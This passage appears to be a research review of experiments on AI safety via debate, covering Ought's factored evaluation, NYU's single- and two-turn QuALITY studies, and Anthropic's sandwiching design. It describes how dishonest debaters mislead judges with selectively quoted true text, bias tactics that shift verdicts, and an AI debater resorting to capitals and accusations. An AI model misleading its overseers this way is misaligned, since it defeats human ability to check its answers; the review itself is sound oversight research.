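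A rule against inventing quotes does not help here, because the quotes are real. A higher character limit would help with some claims, but if the judge has to read most of the text to see why a quote misleads, there is little point in selecting quotes.

A second problem arose when an argument lacked a crucial piece of evidence. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims shows that the reviewer was glad the political statement had spread, though together they seem to imply it. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic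 treatment of history.

The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out. They could only quote from the Ebert review, which would not contain a comment on the argument such as "nothing here shows why the reviewer was excited". Ought examined the errors made at a more lenient setting, where nine false claims had passed. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of those cases, and ambiguous or figurative quotes contributed to three.

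The limits on quotation also made some true claims hard to support. A review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short extracts may not be enough to show that it is. At the same setting, 12 true claims failed, six of them at least partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, with supporting quotes and further rebuttals. The expert could then say what was missing or summarize context from across the review, but judges would have to decide whether to trust the summary. The change would also bring the method closer to debate. Ought did not test it in this experiment. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on the announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), that the results did not seem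 very conclusive. He had found none of the planned follow-ups and asked what had happened to them.

A debater can mislead by selecting and arranging true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a case in which the judge still reaches the right verdict, but the debater can choose among acceptable statements to convey information that serves some other aim. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

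Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about verdicts in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. Language models, instructed to use only facts from the story, argued over which of two suspects was guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

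The study was too small to show which tactics worked, and the researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the tactic.

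## New York University's single-turn study, April 2022

Ought's judges each rated one step of an argument for a single claim. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to debate, with many more questions. Their judges read one short argument for each of two rival answers, along with quotations from a story, and picked the answer they believed was correct. The debate was single-turn, so neither side could reply to the other.

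Most of the team worked at New York University. Ethan Perez, one of the three lead authors, had also led the 2019 study in which programs picked sentences as evidence. The team wanted to collect arguments that language models could learn from, so that the models could argue for an answer and cite evidence for it. They first needed to know whether such arguments help anyone, so they hired people to write them. If arguments by skilled writers who had read the story didn't help, a model's imitations probably wouldn't either.

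### Why a long story can stand in for a hard question

OpenAI's team made sure that judges knew less than the debaters by asking about physics, and the New York University team did it by limiting the judge's time. A story of about 5,000 words takes roughly 20 minutes to read, and someone who has read it can answer questions that an equally intelligent person who has only 90 seconds with it cannot. The researchers can get the right answers from careful readers, without hiring experts or training anyone in a technical subject.

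This represents only one kind of ignorance, because it leaves out judges who find the subject itself confusing. Barnes and colleagues had preferred physics questions partly for that reason.

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that many of the same researchers had built. The texts are mostly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, with some magazine articles and other nonfiction. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each wrote ten questions about a text, each with four possible answers, and earned a $1.20 bonus for every question that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not.

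Two groups of Mechanical Turk workers tested the questions. In the timed test, five workers tried each question. Each worker read the question and its four options, skimmed or searched the text for 40 seconds, and then had five more seconds to answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. In the untimed test, three or five workers read the whole text, answered the questions, said whether each had a single best answer, and named the most tempting wrong option. The team kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

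To measure how well people can do, the team had new readers answer 367 of the questions without a time limit. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. The large gap between that and 48.2% makes QuALITY useful for testing debate, because it leaves a lot of room for improvement and shows that the questions have answers careful readers agree on.

Many of the questions require interpretation. In a sample of 500, about a third asked for the best description of something, nearly a third asked for a reason, and more than a quarter involved symbolism or a reader's interpretation. The right answer is often the best of the four options rather than one that a particular line could prove.

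Because the stories are fictional, judges can rarely know the answer beforehand. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gives this reason for using QuALITY in a later experiment, in which the judges had no access to the passage. But the wording of the options can hint at the answer. Pang and colleagues trained a model on the questions and options without the texts, and it answered 43.3% of the questions correctly. A person choosing between two options might therefore do somewhat better than 50% without reading the story.

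QuALITY has remained popular for debate experiments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recommends it partly because wrong answers in many other question sets are hard for language models to argue for persuasively. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses it for debates between models.

### Writing the arguments

Parrish and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five hurried workers had chosen it, or if more than half of the careful readers had named it the most tempting. About half of the wrong answers the team used met both conditions. The team dropped questions without a qualifying wrong answer.

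The team recruited the debaters on Upwork, a freelancing website. Of 112 applicants, 24 completed a paid trial in which they wrote ten arguments about a story. Two team members graded how convincing the arguments were and how useful the quotations were, and hired the best 14 writers.

A writer read the full story and argued for one of the two answers to each question. An argument could be up to 500 characters long, or about 85 words, and needed one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Each writer defended right and wrong answers about equally often. The team did not tell writers which answers were right until the judging was over, so a writer who had misunderstood the story could have defended a wrong answer believing it was right.

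Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Before starting the next round, writers could see how many judges each of their arguments had convinced, which gave them some of the practice that Irving and Askell had wanted for debaters.

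The bonuses may also have favored the dishonest debater. Convincing the judge was worth five times as much to that debater as to the honest one, whereas in the 2018 proposal it is worth the same to both. The dishonest debater therefore had more reason to spend time polishing an argument, though none of the writers had much time. The researchers estimated that each story took about an hour, and writers produced about 14 arguments per story, so they had around four minutes for each, even before subtracting reading time.

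The team released the arguments for 1,472 questions about 112 stories, leaving out any in QuALITY's secret test set. Each argument came with 2.4 snippets on average.

### Si and the Kudos Room

Parrish and colleagues illustrate the format with a question about *Spaceman on a Spree*, by Mack Reynolds (1963). Its hero, Si Pond, is the world's last trained space pilot, and his employers give him a banquet when he retires. He goes to celebrate at the Kudos Room, a hotel bar known for its famous guests, where a woman recognises him. The question is what showed that Si was humble. The right answer is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, and the wrong one is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

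The honest debater argued that Si looks up to the Kudos Room, is surprised when Natalie recognises him, and seems to play down his accomplishments. All three of that debater's snippets came from the bar scene. The dishonest debater argued that Si cares nothing for symbols of prestige such as gold watches and wants only enough money for life's necessities. In one of that debater's snippets, from the opening of the story, Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" as a reward.

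The full story makes the dishonest argument look much weaker. The more tangible reward Si has in mind is company-style shares that pay him an income, as the rest of the snippet's last sentence shows. At the banquet he is "grinning inwardly" because his employers can no longer make him fly. The word "quaintness" does appear in the banquet scene, but it describes the watch.

The honest argument has problems too. It describes Natalie as seemingly star-struck, but she turns out to be an agent Si's former employers hired to ruin him so that he will need to work again. It also leaves out what may be the best evidence for the right answer. When Natalie praises Si as a veteran of six exploration runs, he replies "modestly" that two of them only went to the Moon. Neither argument includes the fact that Si wears his pilot's pin to the bar because he thinks a bit of prestige won't hurt, a detail that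 doesn't fit either argument well.

A judge who read only the two arguments would see two believable descriptions of a modest man. In a longer debate, the honest debater could have quoted the inward grin, but here the judge could discover the problem only by looking at the story. Each snippet linked to its place in the text, so a judge who clicked on the one about the reward would have found the shares in the rest of the sentence.

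### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish and colleagues recruited judges on Mechanical Turk. To qualify, workers had to score above 90% on ten questions about five short passages. Of the 400 people who tried, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge. The test measured whether they could read carefully, but not whether they could weigh arguments or spot tricks, which OpenAI had tried to measure with its screening test for critical reasoning.

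Judges could study the question and its two answers for as long as they liked. The story appeared when they started a 90-second timer. When the time ran out, everything except the question and answers disappeared, and judges had 30 more seconds to choose. They could also answer early. They received 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right. The pay was meant to discourage guessing.

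There were three conditions:

- **Passage:** the judge saw only the full story.
- **Passage and snippets:** the judge also saw the snippets that the two debaters had picked, without their arguments.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments:** the judge saw everything.

Three judges answered each question in each condition. Every judge rotated through the conditions, but nobody saw the same question twice.

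About one question in ten was a catch trial, which any attentive person should be able to answer. In the first condition, for example, the judge might have to find out who spoke a particular line, which a keyword search would reveal. In the other two, the researchers supported the wrong answer with snippets or arguments from a different question that made no sense there. Judges who scored below 60% on at least five catch trials in a condition could not continue, but this rule excluded only 6.2% of them. The median score was 88.9%, so carelessness probably does not explain the main results.

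### Snippets helped, and arguments added nothing

Judges were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the story and snippets, so adding the arguments to the snippets did not improve accuracy. This was true whether the researchers counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did.

The paper shows the overall results only as a chart, but it gives percentages for three groups of questions, according to how the wrong answer had qualified:

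| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The three conditions rank in the same order in every row. The first row covers about half of the questions, which is enough to estimate the overall effects without knowing how the rest divide between the other two rows. Overall, snippets raised accuracy by about 5 to 8 percentage points, and adding arguments then lowered it by about 2 or 3.

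The drop is too small to show that the arguments did harm. Three judges for each of 1,472 questions would give more than 4,400 answers per condition. If those answers were all independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 2 points between two conditions. The true margin of error is larger, because each judge answered many questions and several judges answered the same ones. Parrish and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison and concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. But with this much data, they would almost certainly have noticed a 10-point gain in accuracy from the arguments.

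In the best condition, judges with snippets answered correctly about 73% of the time with two options, far below the 93.5% that Pang and colleagues' careful readers reached with four. Debate would have to close most of that gap to replace reading the story.

The last row of the table shows that judges who saw only the story did worst on the questions whose wrong answers had tempted careful readers but not hurried ones. Parrish and colleagues had expected the opposite, because this condition was very similar to QuALITY's hurried test. They suggested that judges might have found more of the answers this time because they had longer to search and fewer options to consider, but said they had no compelling explanation.

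### How judges used the arguments

The judges may not have had time to read the arguments, which could explain the null result. Two arguments of the maximum length contain about 170 words, and the snippets could easily add another 200. Reading all this at an ordinary speed takes about 90 seconds, which leaves no time for the story.

The researchers had tested different time limits with an earlier group of about 55 judges, whose decisions also determined the writers' bonuses. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers tried 90 seconds and then 120. Accuracy barely changed from 60 to 90 seconds and fell slightly at 120. Extra time helped most when judges had only the story to search. Parrish and colleagues concluded that short reading time was probably not the main reason the arguments didn't help.

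This is reasonable evidence about small changes to the limit, but even two minutes is very short. OpenAI's team had given judges up to ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and its earlier judges had spent about an hour. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that people might have rushed just as much with 120 seconds as with 60.

The main judges also tended to answer before the time ran out. They took a median of 69 seconds with only the story, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. The arguments added only three seconds, though reading two full-length ones at an ordinary speed would take about 40 seconds. Judges must have skimmed them, skipped them on many questions, or read them instead of looking at the story. If judges read them instead of the story, the arguments may have been useful, but no more so than the reading they replaced.

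The researchers sent a paid survey to the 102 judges who had answered at least ten questions in every condition, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21, or 23%, said they did not trust the arguments and had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers the researchers could not classify.

Mistrust was sensible, since one of the two arguments always defended a wrong answer. The researchers had hoped that judges would compare the arguments critically rather than stop reading. They wondered whether it was a mistake to give people misleading information from the outset. But AI models already give people false explanations, and these could do more harm when readers haven't been warned that they may be wrong.

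Mistrust does not explain the whole result. In the condition with arguments, judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, both with and without arguments. The survey cannot show that reading the snippets caused this difference, because the answers were self-reported and more careful people may have been more likely to read the snippets. But if the arguments had been very helpful to anyone who read them, there should have been some sign of it in these results.

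The arguments influenced judges but didn't lead them towards the truth. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so this preference could not improve accuracy overall. Each additional snippet raised an answer's chances of being chosen by 4.2 percentage points when judges also saw the arguments, and by 2.8 points when they did not. Judges seem to have treated the amount of support for an answer as a sign of its quality, a habit that a dishonest debater could easily exploit.

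The researchers also looked for words or phrases that made arguments more persuasive, but found no clear pattern. The most common words in both successful and unsuccessful arguments were ones like "ship" and "planet", as expected with science fiction.

Judges improved only slightly with practice, by about 4 points between their first ten questions and their last ten in each condition, and most of the gain came after the first 20 questions. Because they improved just as much when they saw no arguments, the gain does not suggest that they were learning to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Some judges were consistently better than others, but those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

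### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the study's title, which says that single-turn debate does not help. The snippets that judges saw in the second condition were part of the debate too, since each debater had read the whole story and chosen the passages that best supported their answer. Comparing the second condition with the third therefore shows only what the debaters' prose adds once the judge has their evidence. Comparing the third condition with the first, where judges had only the story, shows the effect of the whole debate, which raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

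The study also does not show that rivalry between the debaters helped. A neutral person who picked out relevant passages might have helped just as much, but the study did not test this. In the 2019 study by Perez and colleagues, sentences that resembled the question worked almost as well as sentences chosen to support particular answers. The snippets in the 2022 study may have helped mainly by saving judges from having to search 5,000 words for the right scene.

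The arguments are also hard to separate from the snippets, because the debaters chose their snippets to go with an argument, and some of the snippets would have made little sense without one. If the debaters had known that judges would see only snippets, they might have picked different ones, and judges in the second condition might have done even better.

Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges did better with 90 seconds to read a story and arguments than with 90 seconds to read the story and some quotations. The judges could always look at the story, so reading the arguments left them less time for it. An AI system might argue about something its judge cannot look up at all. Arguments could then help more, because the judge has nothing better to read, or help less, because nothing stops the debaters from misleading the judge.

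Parrish and colleagues described the experiment as a case study and wrote that it "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They suggested that the arguments might have misled some judges partly because the two sides wrote them independently. Debaters could not point out flaws in the opposing argument, so judges had to find them on their own. The same group tested counter-arguments later that year.

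They also considered the time limit more artificial than they would have liked. They thought debate might be most useful for long texts, where anyone could find the answer given enough time, and for dense technical texts, where finding it takes expert knowledge, but they had tested only long texts.

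## New York University's two-turn study, October 2022

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments in the April study had not helped partly because neither debater could respond to the other. If debate works through rebuttal, adding counter-arguments should help.

Sam Bowman leads the New York University group. When he announced the April result in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman 2022), some people who replied expected more turns to help. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle the questions, though they might have to become complicated. He thought a failure would be significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning. Barnes guessed that the debates were just too shallow. Bowman said that single-turn debate needs an extremely careful judge and that more turns would probably be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence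 the discussion.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested the smallest version of this idea by keeping the April questions, arguments and snippets and adding one counter-argument to each argument. Bowman described the study as a quick test of whether longer debates on these questions would be worth the effort.

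### New writers for the rebuttals

The team again recruited writers on Upwork. Fourteen applicants completed a paid trial, in which each wrote 15 counter-arguments about one story. Two graders scored every counter-argument from 1 to 5 on how convincing it was, how useful its snippets were and how directly it answered its target. To get full marks for directness, a writer had to point out a relevant deficiency in the target argument and give evidence against that argument. The team hired the best applicants (10 according to the paper's main text, 12 according to its appendix).

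For each question, a writer could read the whole story, both answers and both original arguments, and wrote a rebuttal to one of the arguments. Writers were told to respond to that argument, not simply make a new case for the other answer. They could also include snippets. The original writers could not reply, so the exchange ended after one objection to each side. This corresponds to the end of step two of the first round in OpenAI's structured debates, before anyone had conceded or challenged an objection.

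Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge they convinced of 20 cents if they were defending the right answer or 75 cents if they were defending the wrong one. If a judge declined to choose, the dishonest writer still received 75 cents and the honest writer received nothing. A dishonest writer therefore only had to leave the judge unsure, which is easier than persuading someone of a falsehood. But the bonuses depended on what judges in a pilot decided after looking at the story, so writers had a reason to avoid claims that judges could quickly see were false.

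### Choosing the judges and the time limit

The April judges had come from Mechanical Turk. This time the team hired freelancers, expecting them to be more likely to finish a whole batch of questions. Applicants had to say whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and write a short, persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The team rated 56 of the 144 applicants as strong and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

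All 32 took part in a pilot in which they judged each question three times. They judged once after reading the original snippets, with or without the arguments, and again after reading the second round of material, both times with no time limit and no access to the story. For the third judgment, they could look at the story for up to five minutes. The team kept the 16 judges who were most accurate on the third judgment. This selected people who were good at reaching the right answer with the story in front of them, but they may not have been the best at weighing arguments.

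In the pilot, the 16 selected judges took a median of 73 seconds on the first judgment, 56 on the second and 117 on the third. Three-quarters of the first judgments took no more than 101 seconds, and three-quarters of the third took no more than 195. These two figures add up to 296 seconds, so the team limited each judgment to 5 minutes in the main experiment.

In the main experiment, judges judged each question twice, with access to the story both times. They saw the original round of material before the first judgment and the counter-round before the second. In half of the comparison, they saw both the debaters' arguments and the snippets, and in the other half, only the snippets. The researchers omitted a story-only condition because the April study had already shown that snippets help.

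Judges could spend up to ten minutes on a question, compared with 90 seconds in April, so lack of reading time is a much weaker explanation for a null result here. But ten minutes is about half the time it takes to read a typical story in full, so the gap between what the judges and debaters knew was smaller than before, and the debaters had less to add.

### When it paid to abstain

Judges answered on a seven-position slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on either side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in that side's answer. Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether judges could tell when they were unsure, because a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer when the stakes are high. In April, Bowman had similarly asked whether debate "tends to fail gracefully", with every outcome either correct or a draw.

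The researchers used two bonus schemes, one after the other. In the simple scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents. In the stricter scheme, it earned 20 cents. The other bonuses, in dollars, were:

| Confidence | Simple, right | Simple, wrong | Stricter, right | Stricter, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | +0.30 | −0.05 | +0.35 | −0.17 |
| Moderate | +0.45 | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.33 |
| Complete | +0.60 | −0.60 | +0.45 | −0.55 |

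If a judge under the simple scheme has a probability p of being right, answering with slight confidence earns 0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns 0.15. The two are equal when 0.35p = 0.20, or p is about 57%. Parrish and colleagues gave the threshold as 60% because they compared the strategies in steps of five percentage points. By the same algebra, complete confidence becomes the best choice once p passes two-thirds, which they gave as 70%.

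The simple scheme gave judges very little reason to abstain. A judge who had no idea and guessed with slight confidence would earn 12.5 cents on average, only 2.5 cents less than by abstaining. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey, several said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the point of the task was to pick an answer.

The researchers therefore introduced the stricter scheme, under which a pure guess earned 11 cents less on average than abstaining. Judges earned more by abstaining unless they were at least 71% sure, and expressing complete confidence was the best choice only above about 81% (the paper rounds these figures to 75% and 85%). The researchers also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

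### The results

The table shows the percentage of answers that were right, wrong or abstentions. The last column gives accuracy when abstentions are left out.

| Scheme | What judges saw | Judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Snippets | First | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
| Simple | Snippets | Second | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| Simple | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
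| Simple | Snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Stricter | Snippets | First | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Stricter | Snippets | Second | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Stricter | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| Stricter | Snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

Under the simple scheme, judges who had read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 78% with arguments and 81% without. Under the stricter scheme, accuracy was 83% with or without arguments.

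These figures compare the whole debate with snippets alone, but the hypothesis was about counter-arguments. The change in accuracy from the first judgment to the second tests it more directly. Under the simple scheme, accuracy fell by 0.4 points after judges read the counter-arguments, and by the same amount when they read no arguments and just judged again. Under the stricter scheme, it rose by just under one point in both cases. The counter-arguments seem to have had no effect on accuracy beyond that of judging a second time.

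Parrish and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between conditions are larger than chance variation among the judges would explain. With abstentions left out, they found no significant effect on accuracy from the arguments, the bonus scheme, whether a judgment was the first or the second, or any combination of these. When they used all seven positions of the slider, only the bonus scheme had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01), so the bonuses did affect how judges answered.

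Judges' confidence followed a similar pattern. Under the simple scheme, judges who saw arguments were completely or strongly sure of a wrong answer more often than judges who didn't, and were less often that sure of the right one. Under the stricter scheme, arguments made judges slightly less likely to be confident in an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

The stricter scheme reduced both wrong and correct answers. Without arguments, judges abstained 11.9 percentage points more often at the second judgment than under the simple scheme. Correct answers fell by 8.1 points and wrong answers by 3.8, so judges lost about two correct answers for each wrong one they avoided. With arguments, they lost about one correct answer for each wrong one avoided (7.5 points against 7.4). This comparison assumes that the questions were equally hard under both schemes, and the judges had also had more practice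 by the time they reached the stricter one. Even under the stricter scheme, more than 13% of all answers were wrong, so the debates did not fail gracefully in Bowman's sense.

### What so few judges can rule out

The 12 in F(1,12) corresponds to 13 judges, so the analysis seems to have left out three of the 16 selected judges. Each judge answered many questions, which helps in estimating that judge's accuracy but is less useful for predicting how a different group of judges would respond to arguments.

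If the effect of arguments varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, then with 13 judges the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either side of the average. The measured loss of 3 points under the simple scheme would then be compatible with a true loss of 8 points or a true gain of 1 or 2. The standard deviation is an assumption, but even if it were 20 points, the interval would stop short of a 10-point gain.

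The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the arguments gave these judges no large benefit under these conditions, but it cannot rule out a small one. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Supporting that hypothesis requires other methods, such as an equivalence test, which is used to check whether the effect is smaller than some size that would matter.

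Two null results also don't prove that there is no effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can nearly always "replicate" a null result by making the samples small enough. The April study is the stronger of the two in this respect because it had 194 judges.

The evidence that arguments did harm is weaker than the evidence that they did not help much. Parrish and colleagues reported slightly lower accuracy with arguments under the simple scheme, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggested that arguments may be more harmful when little is at stake and have no effect when more is. But they found no significant interaction between the arguments and the bonus scheme, so the difference between the schemes could also be chance. The small drop in April was in the same direction, which weakly suggests harm.

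### Were the counter-arguments any good?

Poor writing could also explain the result, so four members of the team read four randomly chosen stories and rated everything the writers had produced about them. Two people rated each question from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a more convincing argument for the same answer. Original arguments averaged 7.5 when they defended right answers and 7.2 when they defended wrong ones, while counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The two raters typically differed by less than two points.

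The raters found that 90% of the counter-arguments on the honest side and 85% of those on the dishonest side clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer. Writers might instead have just written a better version of the case for their own side, since judges' choices determined the bonuses.

So the writers did roughly what the experiment required. But the ratings measure how close each writer came to the strongest argument available, so a weak dishonest argument can still score highly. The researchers also gave the ratings themselves, without an independent measure of how well an argument would help a judge.

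### The alien ship

Parrish and colleagues picked an example at random. It is about *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), a story in which four people climb into an alien ship on the Moon and find that it is carrying them to another planet. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

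The honest debater quoted a passage in which the machine that runs the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The debater ended by saying that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is true but impossible to prove with a snippet.

The dishonest debater used the same quotation. It refers to "masters" in the plural, while the right answer has a single master, and the debater said that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. In a second snippet, Kane, a passenger, repeats the machine's remark and asks, "What does that indicate to you?" The dishonest debater claimed that Kane was hinting at bounty hunters. The snippet stops just before Kane answers his own question by explaining that the machine has a conscience. He uses that conscience to make the machine turn back, by threatening to kill everyone on board.

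In the second turn, the honest side quoted the best evidence in the debate, the machine's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The dishonest side called the original honest argument deceptive for hiding the masters' ill intent, and said the masters had set a trap for these particular people. It quoted "The end of the line" and "like rabbits in a snare". Both quotations are real, but Kane says the first when he reaches a blank wall at the end of a corridor, and the masters had left the ship on the Moon thousands of years earlier for whoever might find it.

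Here the honest side used its counter-argument to give the judge a quotation that fits one answer and not the other, as rebuttal is supposed to do. It could also say plainly that something was missing from the story, which the second expert in Ought's experiment could not do. But the dishonest side also had a second turn, and used it to present new misleading quotations that nobody could then correct. A judge would have found the corridor by looking up "The end of the line", but otherwise would have seen two sides accusing each other, each with quotations.

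A third turn might have helped the dishonest side too. The honest counter-argument said that the story never refers to the passengers as captives, but Kane complains that they will be prisoners. A dishonest debater could have used Kane's complaint to make the honest side look careless.

### Factual and interpretive questions

On questions with a factual answer, such as the one about the alien ship, the raters found that writers defending the right answer built their case around a few key snippets. They found that writers defending the wrong answer took facts out of context or lied, and were at a strong disadvantage.

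Other questions asked readers to interpret something, such as a story's mood. The two sides seemed more evenly matched on these questions, and several raters thought some of them were debatable. Both answers could be correct, with one better or more complete than the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected that interpretive questions make reading comprehension especially hard for debate. This was an impression from reading the debates, and they did not report judges' accuracy separately for the two kinds of question.

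Barnes had come to a similar view after trying debates about a short story. In the discussion under Bowman's post, Barnes explained that people often can't say why they think a text implies something. They start with an expectation of what the author might mean and adjust it based on style and word choice, without knowing exactly which words changed their minds. This makes it hard for an honest debater to defend the right answer, because they can't defend reasons they can't identify. The honest debater also has trouble when ten quotations each weakly support an answer, because they have to estimate how much each one adds and convince the judge that the quotations don't all make the same point.

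One reader objected that a question with good arguments for two answers must be a poor one. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and that people who read without a time limit got about 90% of the questions right. This is a good answer for most of the questions, but some probably are arguable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which also used QuALITY, debaters who had read the stories rated the official answer as totally ambiguous in 10% of cases and as more likely wrong than right in another 3%. On such questions, the judge has to guess what the question's writer had in mind, and a debate about the story may not help.

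### How far the conclusion reaches

Parrish and colleagues concluded in their abstract that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. This claim is broader than their experiment supports. They tested one exchange of written arguments, with a judge who could not ask questions but could consult the story throughout. In the paper's conclusion, they acknowledged that debate might still help in other settings, such as highly technical tasks.

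The New York University team's choice of judges may have made a benefit harder to find. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers weakened the AI judge and found that each extra turn then helped more. With a critique and a rebuttal, the weakened judge supported almost the same final accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. If human judges respond similarly, the New York University team had kept the half of its judges who had the least to gain from extra turns. In the AI experiment, the extra turn also had a drawback, because the debater who spoke last began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent.

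Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no measurable benefit from extra turns. One AI model solved programming or logic problems, a second (the critic) said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models, and nearly all of the improvement came from its opening statement. Extra turns do not guarantee either of the conditions the critic needed to help: it had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check its claims instead of just repeating them.

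After the follow-up, Bowman said the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", and not with such tight limits on time and discussion. It was already looking for other settings, and its next experiment used longer debates in which the judge could ask questions but could not open the story.

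## How researchers read the results, and the 2023 experiment that found a benefit

Bowman called the April 2022 result "a very slight update" towards the view that debate is hard to use in practice, and didn't think it should change anyone's mind unless they were interested in this exact, very restricted version of debate. The group had already accepted that debate would sometimes fail, and mainly wanted to know which kinds of questions it could settle. Christiano thought the result was a good foundation for testing more sophisticated protocols, and regretted that researchers rarely publish early negative findings.

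In their April paper, Parrish and colleagues, including Perez and Bowman, suspected that debaters needed to answer each other. In October, Parrish and colleagues, now without Perez, found that counter-arguments made no clear difference either. They put more of the blame on the task, writing that the advantage debate has elsewhere "may not translate to reading comprehension tasks".

If reading comprehension itself was the problem, longer debates about the same kind of story should fail too. The group's next debate experiment tested this, because it used QuALITY again.

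### Questioning an unreliable model

While the group was piloting that experiment, Bowman and Perez were working on another at the AI company Anthropic, in which people answered difficult questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had named "sandwiching". The experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but does worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the experimenters use the experts' answers to check whether they succeeded.

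Five people answered 100 QuALITY questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. They had five minutes per question, and both they and the model had the story. Five others did the same for MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology, but with no time limit. Every question had four options, and participants learned the right answer after each question.

| Who answered | QuALITY | MMLU |
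|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Experts or careful readers (earlier estimates) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

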